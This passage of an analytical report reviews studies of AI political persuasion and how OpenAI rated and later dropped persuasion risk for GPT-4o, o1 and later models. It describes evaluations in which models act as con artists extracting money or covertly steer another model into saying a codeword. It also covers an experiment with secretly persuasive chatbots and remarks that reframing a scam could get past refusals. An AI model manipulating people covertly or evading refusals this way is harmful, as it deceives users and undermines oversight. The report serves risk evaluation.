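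The paper originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* because fixing a calculation error raised the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and that no method of personalising added more than one point. On this evidence, the tailoring that Mowshowitz asked about would make little difference.

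Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which may be why it did no better than people when it didn't have the personal details. AI has a much larger advantage when it can write at length. Hackenburg and colleagues ran text experiments with British participants that compared AI with various human persuaders, some of whom had weeks to prepare and could win £1,000. Participants rated a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political.

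| Persuader | Shift in opinion relative to the control group |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 to 14 points |

The AI figure pools six models, including GPT-4o, and most of the others are newer. It probably overstates how persuasive GPT-4o was in 2024.

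*Levers* reports a separate figure for GPT-4o, but no human comparison. The version of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024, two days before OpenAI published its system card, moved opinions by 8.62 points on a scale from 0 to 100. British adults rated a policy statement, chatted with a model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The published version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, reports 42,357 participants. The preprint's figure of 76,977 seems to count some people more than once.

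These two sets of experiments can be compared roughly, although the policy issues and the instructions to the models differed. GPT-4o moved opinions nearly twice as far as a random layperson and about as far as an elite debater. One of OpenAI's benchmarks for Medium was a conversation with a random person, and GPT-4o's chatbot seems to have comfortably exceeded it.

Much of AI's advantage appears to come from how much information it can supply. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A chatbot that makes many doubtful claims could therefore be very persuasive.

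### Is a conversation more persuasive than an article?

The evidence is mixed on whether conversation is more persuasive than a static message. *Levers*, the largest study, found that GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive in conversation than in 200-word messages, which implies that the messages moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the advantage was 3.60 points. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Levers* noted that its result contradicted recent studies, but described them as smaller.

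These figures make it possible to estimate how far conversation alone could account for GPT-4o's three wins in OpenAI's twelve comparisons. Suppose six of the comparisons involved a chatbot, GPT-4o's articles were exactly as persuasive as the professionals', and its chatbots had the 2.94-point advantage from *Levers*. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, a chatbot would have a 32% chance of a significant lead in each comparison, using a one-sided 5% test. An article would have a 5% chance. The expected number of wins would be

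6 × 0.32 + 6 × 0.05 ≈ 2.2.

Three wins would then be unsurprising, even if GPT-4o wrote no better than the professionals. With 2,000 people in each group, the chatbots would win nearly all six of their comparisons, so only three wins in total would suggest that conversation gave them a smaller advantage than in *Levers*.

### How much do the prompt and the version matter?

*Levers* suggests that the better prompting Stein-Perlman wondered about could have helped a fair amount, at least in conversation. Across all the models, a prompt to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, while a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.34. Testers who used only the basic instruction would have missed about a fifth of the effect.

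More elaborate methods added less. *Levers* trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade people, then had it choose the best of 20 candidates at each turn. This added an average of 0.80 points for the four leading models tested, two of which were versions of GPT-4o. The same kind of method added 2.32 points for weaker open models, so it may help a propagandist without access to the best models.

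OpenAI's own later training had a bigger effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points, over a third more than the August 2024 version, although *Levers* treated the two as equal in scale. Its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. A persuasion rating for one version of GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to later versions.

### Does speech make a difference?

Few studies directly compare AI speech with AI writing. The closest evidence comes from Frantzi and colleagues, who had British participants talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The study had 616 participants, including a control group who recorded their own views without talking to the model. For some participants, the researchers told GPT-4o to defend one side, but they did not tell it to persuade anyone.

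GPT-4o moved opinions towards its side by 0.96 points on a scale from 0 to 10 when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and by 0.38 points when it argued the opposite. With no assigned position, it still moved people 0.37 points in the feminist direction. The largest effect equals 9.6 points on a 100-point scale, similar to GPT-4o's effect in written conversations in *Levers*.

The experiment had no written version, so it can't show whether speech helped. GPT-4o supplied the words but a separate speech model read them out, so the results are only indirect evidence about GPT-4o's native voice, which OpenAI rated Low.

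Frantzi and colleagues also examined sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and affirm what they already believe. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was "noticeably more sycophantic", validating people's doubts and fuelling their anger. Sycophancy differs from political persuasion, in which someone uses a model to move people towards a position they didn't hold. OpenAI's August 2024 experiment measured shifts of opinion on chosen political topics, so it was not designed to detect sycophancy. Frantzi and colleagues found sycophancy in at least 87% of conversations in every version of their experiment. It was associated with how persuasive people thought the model had been, but not with changes in their opinions.

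### Do the effects last beyond a week?

AI's persuasive effects have lasted in text experiments. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect was then 1.9 points, which was small but still statistically significant. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

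Changes in opinions of candidates can also last. In a 2025 *Nature* experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues, about 2,300 Americans chatted with a bot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris a few months before the 2024 election. Participants first rated the candidates on a 100-point scale and explained their preferences, and the researchers gave these explanations to the bot, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reported that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris bot. About a third of the effect remained after a month, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. This experiment is evidence about chatbots of GPT-4o's generation, not about GPT-4o specifically.

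| Experiment | Persuader | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levers* | GPT-4o | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Chatbots supporting a candidate | About a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Six AI models, including GPT-4o | Five to ten months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Humans | Five to ten months | 5% |

The effects seem to fade quickly at first, then more slowly. If 39% of an effect survived each month, less than 1% would be left after five months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 14% left after five to ten months. The figures come from different models and participants, so this is only a rough pattern.

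OpenAI's voice study found that only about 14% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained after a week, but it may have been too small to detect a lasting effect of ordinary size. If 40% of the original 5.74-point effect had survived, the true effect at one week would have been 2.3 points. OpenAI measured 0.82 points, which is compatible with 2.3 given the illustrative margin of error of 2.5 points.

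### Would these effects carry over to an election?

The effects measured in these experiments would probably carry over only in part to real campaigns, because a campaign can't make voters pay attention. Participants in *Levers* could leave after two turns and still be paid, and they stayed for seven on average. But they had signed up for a paid study, and the researchers doubted that people would sustain such demanding political conversations elsewhere.

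Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion outside a survey. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from three US states use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income at the end.

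Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If these opinions are treated as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Of the people with a covertly persuasive chatbot, 40% never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. Adjusting for how many people received the arguments roughly doubles the covert effect, to 0.068 standard deviations, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words compared with 212, and many came long enough before the final survey for their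 effect to fade.

The models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, were both highly persuasive about basic income in a separate survey experiment, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the weak result. Participants also noticed the manipulation. They rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The experiment is a good test of what could happen if a company secretly steered its own users, but a weaker test of the danger OpenAI had in mind, a propagandist using GPT-4o to produce material for other people. Voters can come across an AI-written article or social media post without opening a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public.

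Few people seek out political material from chatbots on their own. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of them, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. People who raise politics are likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

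Campaigns could pay people to talk to an AI, but this may not be cheaper than ordinary campaigning. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates that ordinary campaigning costs about $100 for each voter it wins over, assuming that a five-point effect in a survey shrinks to 0.05 points in real-world conditions. It puts the cost of recruiting someone for an AI conversation through an online survey platform at $2.39. To match ordinary campaigning, the conversation would therefore have to permanently win over 2.39% of participants. Hackenburg and colleagues found an AI effect of 1.9 points after five to ten months, but they measured agreement with policies rather than votes.

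Opposing campaigns also respond to each other, but most of these experiments exposed each person to only one side. If two parties used equally persuasive models to reach the same voters, much of the effect might cancel out. A party with a better model or more money could still gain, and a shift of one point could decide a very close race.

It is also uncertain how far a change of opinion leads to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour, which the researchers studied with petitions. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act. In their own fundraising experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus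 to charity than professional canvassers did. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

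## How was persuasion rated for o1?

OpenAI rated o1 a Medium risk for persuasion in September 2024 and again in December, but both times it reported no experiment on whether the model changed people's opinions. For GPT-4o, it had surveyed people about politics after they read or heard the model's output or talked with it. For o1, it asked people to judge the model's writing and had the model try to manipulate GPT-4o in two games.

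o1 is a language model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The company released it in two stages. An early version, o1-preview, appeared on 12 September 2024 together with o1-mini, a faster model that is particularly good at coding. The full o1 followed on 5 December. Each release had its own system card.

### The ratings and the reasons for them

In the September card, OpenAI (2024) rated both models Medium because their written arguments were about as persuasive as human writing on the same topics. It decided against High because the models did not outperform top human writers. OpenAI had called GPT-4o's rating borderline five weeks earlier, but it did not describe either of these ratings that way.

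The Medium rating applied both before and after mitigation. OpenAI tested research versions of the models that lacked the extra safety training and near-final versions that had it, and published results for both. This was an improvement on the GPT-4o card, which had only one persuasion score. But the Safety Advisory Group gave the models the same ratings after mitigation as before it, "to err on the side of caution", rather than using the second set of results to reach a separate rating.

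In December, OpenAI rated the full o1 Medium for persuasion both before and after mitigation, for essentially the same reason and with the same four tests. This time it also added refusals for political persuasion tasks and stepped up its monitoring of misuse, according to a company statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. The framework required neither step at Medium, but OpenAI wanted to be prepared before a model reached High. Mowshowitz did not expect o1 to be dangerously persuasive, and he still doubted that refusals aimed at politics would help much.

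### The four tests

For each category, OpenAI's Preparedness team used "indicators", tests whose results point to a possible risk level. When a model reached or came close to an indicator's threshold, the Safety Advisory Group looked at the data more closely before deciding on a rating. OpenAI published the following persuasion results in September. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the version without safeguards and the second is for the version with them.

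| Test and measure | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView: percentile among human replies | 78.1 | 68.4 / 69.5 | 75.7 / 81.8 |
| Political posts: share of comparisons won against GPT-4o | 50% (baseline) | 48.3% / 46.8% | 48.8% / 53.9% |
| MakeMePay: conversations that ended in a payment | 1.1% | 14.8% / 0.7% | 25.8% / 11.6% |
| MakeMePay: share of the available money obtained | 0.1% | 2.1% / 0.1% | 4.6% / 3.2% |
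| MakeMeSay: games won | 26.2% | 48.1% / 38.9% | 49.8% / 49.0% |

OpenAI labelled MakeMePay and MakeMeSay "contextual". This probably means the group considered their results but had no threshold for either test, and that the Medium rating was based mainly on the two writing tests. OpenAI's stated reason for the rating mentions only written arguments, which fits this reading.

### ChangeMyView: beating replies on Reddit

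ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with about four million members. A user posts an opinion with reasons for it, and other users try to change their mind. If a reply changes the original poster's view, they award it a "delta". In OpenAI's example, the poster thinks visitors should take their shoes off by default.

OpenAI collected posts from the forum, along with persuasive replies by human users, and prompted its models to write replies to the same posts. It then showed evaluators a post with either a human reply or a model's, and asked them to grade the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 evaluations, it calculated the probability that a randomly chosen reply by the model had a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply, and called this the model's percentile.

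Suppose that five replies by a model receive grades of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and five human replies receive 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. There are 25 ways to pair a model's reply with a human one. The model's reply has the higher grade in 15 pairs, the grades are equal in six, and the human reply has the higher grade in four. The percentile then depends on how one treats the ties:

- counting only outright wins, 15 ÷ 25 = 60%
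- counting each tie as half a win, (15 + 3) ÷ 25 = 72%
- leaving the ties out, 15 ÷ 19 ≈ 79%

OpenAI did not say which method it used. Its definition suggests that it counted only outright wins. Ties are common on a five-point scale, so the choice of method could change a score by many points.

The percentile is also a ranking among replies, although OpenAI described it as a ranking among humans. GPT-4o's 78.1 means that one of its replies would outscore a human reply about 78% of the time, not that GPT-4o is more persuasive than 78% of people, most of whom have never posted on the forum. How impressive the score is depends on how OpenAI chose the "persuasive" human replies. It is more impressive if they had all won a delta, which would put them among the forum's best arguments, than if OpenAI used a looser standard that let in more ordinary replies.

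The decimals make the differences between the models look more certain than they are. If OpenAI divided the 3,000 evaluations equally among the human replies and the six model versions on its chart (including GPT-3.5), each group had about 430. Each percentile would then have a margin of error of about three points, and o1-preview's 3.7-point lead over GPT-4o would be close to the smallest difference the test could detect.

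OpenAI defined "clear superhuman performance" as a score above the 95th percentile, but the five-point scale may make such a score impossible. A model that scored 5 every time could only tie with human replies that also scored 5. If ties count as half a win, the model would stay below the 95th percentile whenever more than 10% of the human replies scored 5. If only outright wins count, that threshold drops to 5%. OpenAI did not publish the distribution of grades, so readers can't tell whether a much more persuasive model would score as superhuman.

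The most important limit is that the original posters, whose views the replies were meant to change, never saw the models' replies. They had read only the human replies, to which they could award a delta. The evaluators judged how persuasive each reply was, and a person can think an argument would persuade someone else without changing their own mind.

OpenAI didn't report checking how well its evaluators' grades predicted real changes of mind, though it could have done so because the outcomes for the human replies are on record. If the evaluators had given higher grades to the replies that won deltas, the percentiles would be much better evidence of persuasion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) describes a similar task for language models, in which a model reads a post and a reply as an outside observer, then predicts whether the poster would award a delta.

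OpenAI could have posted the models' replies on the live forum and counted the deltas, but only by experimenting on users who had not agreed to take part. Another group of researchers later posted AI-generated comments there, and a moderator complained that the bots had falsely claimed to be, for example, a black man and a survivor of sexual assault. The forum's moderators say in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that OpenAI used a downloaded copy of the data, without "experimenting on non-consenting human subjects". OpenAI's method was more ethical than the live experiment. The company could also have recruited consenting participants, as it had for GPT-4o.

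### Political posts: o1 against GPT-4o

In the second writing test, which OpenAI called parallel generation, people read two short political messages by different models as if on social media and chose the more persuasive one. The prompts asked for approaches such as disparagement, sarcasm, virality and logical argument. Both messages in a pair came from the same prompt and supported the same side, so neither model had an easier case to argue.

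GPT-4o was the baseline, so a model that wrote equally persuasive messages would win half of its comparisons. o1-preview with safeguards won 53.9%, which OpenAI described as "not a new tier of capabilities". The other three versions won slightly less than half. OpenAI did not say how many comparisons it ran. It would take about 650 independent comparisons to distinguish a 53.9% win rate from 50%.

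In its overview of the test, OpenAI promises a comparison with "humans and other OpenAI models", but the procedure it describes includes no human-written messages. The test can therefore show whether o1 was more persuasive than GPT-4o, but not where either model falls on the 2023 scale, which defines Medium as comparable to typical human writing.

OpenAI pointed out that the two writing tests ranked the leading models in the same order, with o1-preview with safeguards first, GPT-4o second and o1-preview without safeguards third. It took this "strikingly similar" result as a sign of robustness. The order does match, but the size of the differences doesn't always. If the ChangeMyView grades follow bell curves with the same spread, the percentiles imply how often one model should beat another. For o1-mini with safeguards against GPT-4o, the expected win rate is

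Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.695) − Φ⁻¹(0.781)) ≈ 0.40,

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. In the test of political posts, o1-mini won 46.8%, so it was much closer to GPT-4o than its replies on ChangeMyView suggest. For o1-preview with safeguards, the same calculation gives 55%, close to the 53.9% that OpenAI found. A short post and a reasoned reply call for different skills, so the mismatch for o1-mini is not alarming, but the two tests are not interchangeable measures of persuasiveness.

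In both tests, o1-preview wrote more persuasively with its safety training than without it, by 6.1 points on ChangeMyView and 5.1 points on political posts. OpenAI noted that the research versions went through different post-training from the released ones, so they probably differed in more than their willingness to refuse. The released version's post-training may also have improved its writing. The version without safety training was supposed to reveal the worst case, but OpenAI would have understated the risk if it had tested only that version.

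### MakeMePay: one model asks another for money

In MakeMePay, two language models hold a conversation, one as a con artist and the other as the mark, or intended victim. OpenAI tells the first model that it is a successful con artist and should manipulate the other party into making a payment. It tells the mark that it has just been awarded $100 and should be rational about using the money. GPT-4o always played the mark, and each model under test played the con artist in 1,000 conversations.

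OpenAI measured how many conversations ended in a payment and what share of the possible $100,000 the con artist obtained. o1-preview without safeguards did best, with payments in 25.8% of conversations, but the sums were small, at about $4,600 from 258 payments, or roughly $18 each. With safeguards, it received 116 payments worth about $3,200, or roughly $28 each. The safeguards cut the number of payments by more than half but the money by only about 30%.

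OpenAI attributed the drop mainly to refusals. A model that refuses to play a con artist receives no money, however persuasive it could have been. The effect is clearest for o1-mini, whose payment rate fell from 14.8% to 0.7%. Someone who bypassed the refusals, or described the scam as a charity appeal, might recover most of the original ability.

Refusals also make GPT-4o's score of 1.1% hard to interpret. OpenAI did not say whether that version had safeguards, but it was probably the released model. If so, the fair comparison is with o1-preview's 11.6%, and even that gap could come from GPT-4o refusing more often to run a scam, as well as from any lack of skill. The 25.8% better shows what o1-preview could do when it did not refuse, and OpenAI published no equivalent figure for GPT-4o.

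### MakeMeSay: one model steers another to a word

MakeMeSay tests whether a model, the manipulator, can get its conversation partner, the target, to say a secret codeword such as "crate" or "exhausted" without arousing suspicion. GPT-4o again played the target, standing in for a human, and was not told it was in a game. The manipulator wins only if the target says the codeword and then can't guess it after the game is explained. The rules forbid the manipulator from saying the codeword first. OpenAI ran 32 conversations for each codeword.

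GPT-4o won 26.2% of its games, while o1-preview won about 49%, nearly twice as often, with or without safeguards. OpenAI called this an uplift of about 25%, which is a rounded difference in percentage points. It also noted that success in the game appeared to correlate with a model's general intelligence.

Playing a word game doesn't violate any policy, so models have little reason to refuse, and safeguards affect the results less than they affect MakeMePay's. The game is also further from what most people mean by persuasion. To get someone to say "crate", a model has to steer a conversation and hide its purpose, but it doesn't have to convince them of anything. A swindler needs similar skills to extract a password, so the game fits the 2023 framework, which counts social engineering as persuasion, but it has little bearing on whether o1 could change a voter's mind.

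These games were not new when OpenAI used them for o1. The reference list of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) dates both to 2023 and attributes them to Evals, OpenAI's public collection of tests. That was well before GPT-4o's launch, so OpenAI could have included them in that model's card too.

### What the scores imply about GPT-4o

The September results also bear on GPT-4o's own rating. GPT-4o scored 78.1 on ChangeMyView, well above both versions of o1-mini, which OpenAI rated Medium without qualification. On this test, then, GPT-4o was at least as clearly Medium. The "borderline" rating in August therefore seems to have understated how persuasive the model's writing was, unless OpenAI lowered its threshold in the meantime.

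The test also shows that Medium was easy to reach. GPT-3.5 scored 50.2, so its replies outscored a human reply about half the time. If the human replies were typical of what people write, GPT-3.5 already met the written definition of Medium, and if they were better than typical, GPT-3.5 exceeded it.

OpenAI's description of the newer models as "similarly persuasive" to human writing is modest, since a model whose replies beat human ones about four times in five is better than typical on that measure. The description makes more sense if it means that some people still write as well as the models do. But the framework has no level for a model that is better than most people and worse than the best. High requires the influence of a "country-wide change agent", and OpenAI did not say what percentile that corresponds to. The 95th-percentile mark for "superhuman" performance doesn't settle this,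 because the framework uses that word to explain Critical, the level above High.

### What the change of method gained and lost

The new tests were easier to repeat because OpenAI could run thousands of conversations between models without recruiting anyone or waiting a week for a follow-up survey. Even the two writing tests, which OpenAI (2025) called "human eval" in the later o3-mini system card, needed people only as judges. The new tests also carried no danger of influencing voters. Another study of party preferences would have been more delicate for o1-preview, which OpenAI released less than eight weeks before the US presidential election.

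A repeatable test let OpenAI compare GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two new models on one chart in September, then extend the series in the o3-mini card of January 2025. In that card, OpenAI placed the full o1 between the 80th and 90th percentiles on ChangeMyView and reported that it won 53.3% of comparisons with GPT-4o on political posts. That win rate is almost the same as o1-preview's in September, so the full model does not seem to have been more persuasive than o1-preview in political writing, at least relative to GPT-4o.

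That comparison has a weakness, because GPT-4o kept changing. OpenAI warned in January that its figures for live models came from their latest versions, and by then GPT-4o had risen from 78.1 to between 80 and 90 on ChangeMyView. If OpenAI also updated the GPT-4o that played the mark in MakeMePay, a new model's higher score could mean either that the new model was a better con artist or that GPT-4o had become easier to fool. Using a fixed version of GPT-4o as the mark would have avoided this problem.

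OpenAI gave up direct evidence of persuasion, because none of the four tests measured a change in anyone's opinions. A judge's impression is an imperfect substitute. Frantzi and colleagues' results on sycophancy suggest that what makes a model seem persuasive may not change people's minds. A model could do well on ChangeMyView by sounding fair and well informed without changing most posters' minds.

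The games do measure a result, either a payment or a spoken word, but the one who pays or speaks is a language model. OpenAI did not show that the tactics that work on GPT-4o also work on people. GPT-4o might give $18 to a polite stranger because OpenAI trained it to be helpful, and a person with real money might be much more suspicious. A person might also be more vulnerable, since a con artist can exploit loneliness, fear or greed. With 1,000 conversations, the payment rates are precise to within about three percentage points, but only as estimates of how often GPT-4o pays.

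The new tests also never had o1 try to persuade a person in conversation, the situation in which AI has since proved most persuasive. People only read o1's replies and posts, and its conversations were with GPT-4o. Leaving out conversations with people is a serious omission for a model whose main advance was reasoning, since reasoning could help more with answering a person's particular objections than with writing a social media post.

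Outside the persuasion tests, red teamers told OpenAI that o1-preview was more convincing than GPT-4o in some fields because it gave more detailed answers. OpenAI reported this in its section on hallucinations and warned that people might trust false information more as a result. This fits what Hackenburg and colleagues later found, that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicts how persuasive it is. Recording people's opinions before and after they discussed a political issue with o1 could have shown whether the extra detail also made it better at changing minds. By February 2025, OpenAI had concluded that persuasive writing was only part of the danger. Its *deep research system card* lists personalisation, mass distribution and repeated exposure among the factors OpenAI still needed to assess.

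The new tests are easiest to justify as an alarm. A sudden jump on all four would have shown OpenAI that something had changed and that a slower experiment on people was worth running. By that standard, the September results were fairly reassuring about writing, where o1-preview barely improved on GPT-4o, and less so about manipulation, where it won nearly twice as many word games. The tests are a weaker basis for a rating, because ratings on this scale describe how persuasive a model is to people.

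### Persuasion no longer decided the overall rating

OpenAI also rated o1-preview, o1-mini and the full o1 Medium for CBRN threats. Because a model's overall rating is its highest category rating, these models, unlike GPT-4o, would have been Medium overall even if OpenAI had rated them Low for persuasion.

This made the line between Low and Medium less important and the line between Medium and High more important. The tests were better suited to the first line, because ChangeMyView compares a model with typical users of a forum and the framework defines Medium by typical human persuasion. OpenAI said the models did not reach High because they did not outperform top human writers, but it described no test that compared them with a separate group of top writers.

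### Did the cards appear with their models?

Both o1 cards came out on the day of the release they described. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced that o1-preview was immediately available in ChatGPT, has the same date as the September card. Readers of that card could therefore see the four category ratings and the persuasion results before using the model. GPT-4o's card came out 87 days after the model's release.

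OpenAI published the cards promptly partly because it did not wait to test the exact models it released. In September, it tested a near-final o1-preview and acknowledged that the final version did slightly better on several evaluations. The difference was large on high-school hacking exercises, where the near-final model with safeguards solved 26.7% and the final one 43.0%. OpenAI reported no such update for persuasion, so the final o1-preview may have been somewhat more persuasive than its published scores indicate.

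The mismatch was worse in December. Readers noticed that o1 did worse than o1-preview on many of OpenAI's own tests, even though users found o1 better. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, explained that the company had run the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint (a saved version from partway through training) that was worse at following instructions. He said that rapid progress meant OpenAI had to write more system cards, and that their purpose was to certify that models were not dangerous rather than to show off what they could do.

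Mowshowitz found this unacceptable. The tests were meant to establish whether o1 was safe to release, but OpenAI had run them on a weaker model, labelled the results "o1" and had not explained the difference. He also could not tell whether anyone had tested o1 pro, a more powerful version released at the same time. On 11 December he asked OpenAI which results applied to the released models, and two days later he had no substantive answer. He assumed OpenAI had repeated the tests and reached the same ratings, but wanted the company to say so.

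Persuasion was the area where he thought the old results might still be about right. The December scores showed only a little improvement, which he found believable because o1's strengths did not seem to help much with persuasion. He would not have been surprised if o1 deserved a Medium rating in more categories, but a High rating would have surprised him. He worried more that the same mistakes could one day lead OpenAI to rate a High model as Medium.

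## Why did OpenAI stop rating persuasion, and what took its place?

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 because, it said, the risks did not fit its new criteria for severe harm. In January and February of that year, it had rated four more systems Medium while acknowledging that its tests missed much of the danger. It now relies on rules for users and models, and on investigations of misuse. It also has a second framework, which closely follows a European code of practice and includes risk tiers for "harmful manipulation".

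### The last ratings

The early 2025 ratings covered o3-mini (a small reasoning model), deep research (an agent that searches the web and writes long reports), GPT-4.5 (OpenAI's largest language model at the time) and Operator (an agent that controls a web browser). For the first three, OpenAI reused some or all of the four tests it had run on o1. In one test, people judge the model's replies to Reddit posts, and in another they judge its short political messages. In the third, the model tries to get GPT-4o to hand over money, and in the fourth it tries to get GPT-4o to say a codeword.

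| Test | o3-mini | Deep research | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| ChangeMyView: percentile among human replies | 80 to 90 | 80 to 90 | Not reported |
| Political posts against GPT-4o | Won less than half | Not reported | Not reported |
| MakeMePay: conversations that ended in a payment | 79% without safeguards | 36% | 57% |
| MakeMePay: share of the available money obtained | 9% without safeguards | 21% | Less than 21% |
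| MakeMeSay: games won | 73% without safeguards, 62% as released | 24% | 72% |

OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* rates the model Medium because it wrote about as persuasively as people but not better than top human writers, the same reason the company had given for o1. OpenAI could not give that reason for GPT-4.5 because it reported no test that compared the model with people. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* contains results only from the two games against GPT-4o, and its one-sentence explanation of the rating is that GPT-4.5 had the best performance yet on them. That does not explain why the rating stayed at Medium rather than rising to High.

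The money game had also become harder to interpret. With 1,000 conversations and $100 at stake in each, o3-mini without safeguards collected about $9,000 from 790 payments, or $11 each. Deep research collected about $21,000 from roughly 360 payments, or $58 each. GPT-4.5 was paid more often than deep research but raised less. OpenAI read the conversations and found that this was because GPT-4.5's messages requested just two or three dollars. Which of these two models was better at fraud therefore depends on whether one counts the money or the victims. A fraudster who can contact millions of people might well prefer GPT-4.5's approach.

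OpenAI had noted, for both o1 and o3-mini, that success in the codeword game seemed to correlate with general intelligence. The results in the last two cards are evidence against this. Deep research was among OpenAI's most capable systems but did worse at the game than GPT-4o, while GPT-4.5 did very well despite trailing o1 and o3-mini on most of the company's other risk tests. Developers should therefore test manipulation separately, because they can't safely infer how manipulative a model is from how well it reasons.

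OpenAI did not test Operator for persuasion. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) carried over GPT-4o's Medium rating because Operator was built on that model. OpenAI reasoned that the only new ability was using a browser, which might affect the risks from biology and autonomy, so it retested those two. But an agent that can use a browser can also send emails and post messages, which makes persuasive writing easier to distribute. OpenAI did train Operator to ask the user before taking such actions, and it asked in 92% of the test cases that called for it. Asking guards against the agent's mistakes but not against a propagandist, who would approve the actions.

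### Deep research and the API

In the deep research card, OpenAI justified the Medium rating partly by arguing that anyone planning a mass campaign would probably choose a different model. Deep research wrote impressive arguments, but it was slow, expensive and wordy, and users could run it only a limited number of times. This reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't account for a propagandist who uses deep research once to find the best arguments, then has a cheaper model rewrite them for a million readers.

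OpenAI first expressed doubts about the category in the same card. It wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because real persuasion also depends on how a campaign personalises its content, distributes it and presents it to people over time. The influence operations it had caught on its own platform often involved "repeated exposure or emotional reliance", and none of its tests measured either. OpenAI repeated the passage almost word for word in the GPT-4.5 card.

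Journalists reported that OpenAI was keeping the deep research model out of its API, which developers use to build on its models, until it had finished this rethink. The card's persuasion section doesn't mention the API, so the reported link is unconfirmed. OpenAI later added deep research versions of o3 and o4-mini to the API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*. By then it had dropped persuasion from the framework. Developers could now run the models from their own software, which weakened the argument that tight limits on use made deep research unsuitable for campaigns.

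### How a risk qualifies for tracking

The revised framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a similar Meta policy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

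OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they fail. The right-hand column below is therefore this report's assessment of persuasion against the criteria, not OpenAI's.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Probably. A model could help someone incite mass violence |
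| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Not with the published tests |
| Severe | A plausible scenario that reaches the threshold in deaths or dollars | Doubtful. Damage to an election doesn't count in itself |
| Net new | An outcome that was out of reach in 2021 at that scale or cost, or for that actor | Probably. Millions of cheap, tailored conversations are new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly put right | Usually not, though a country can rarely rerun an election |

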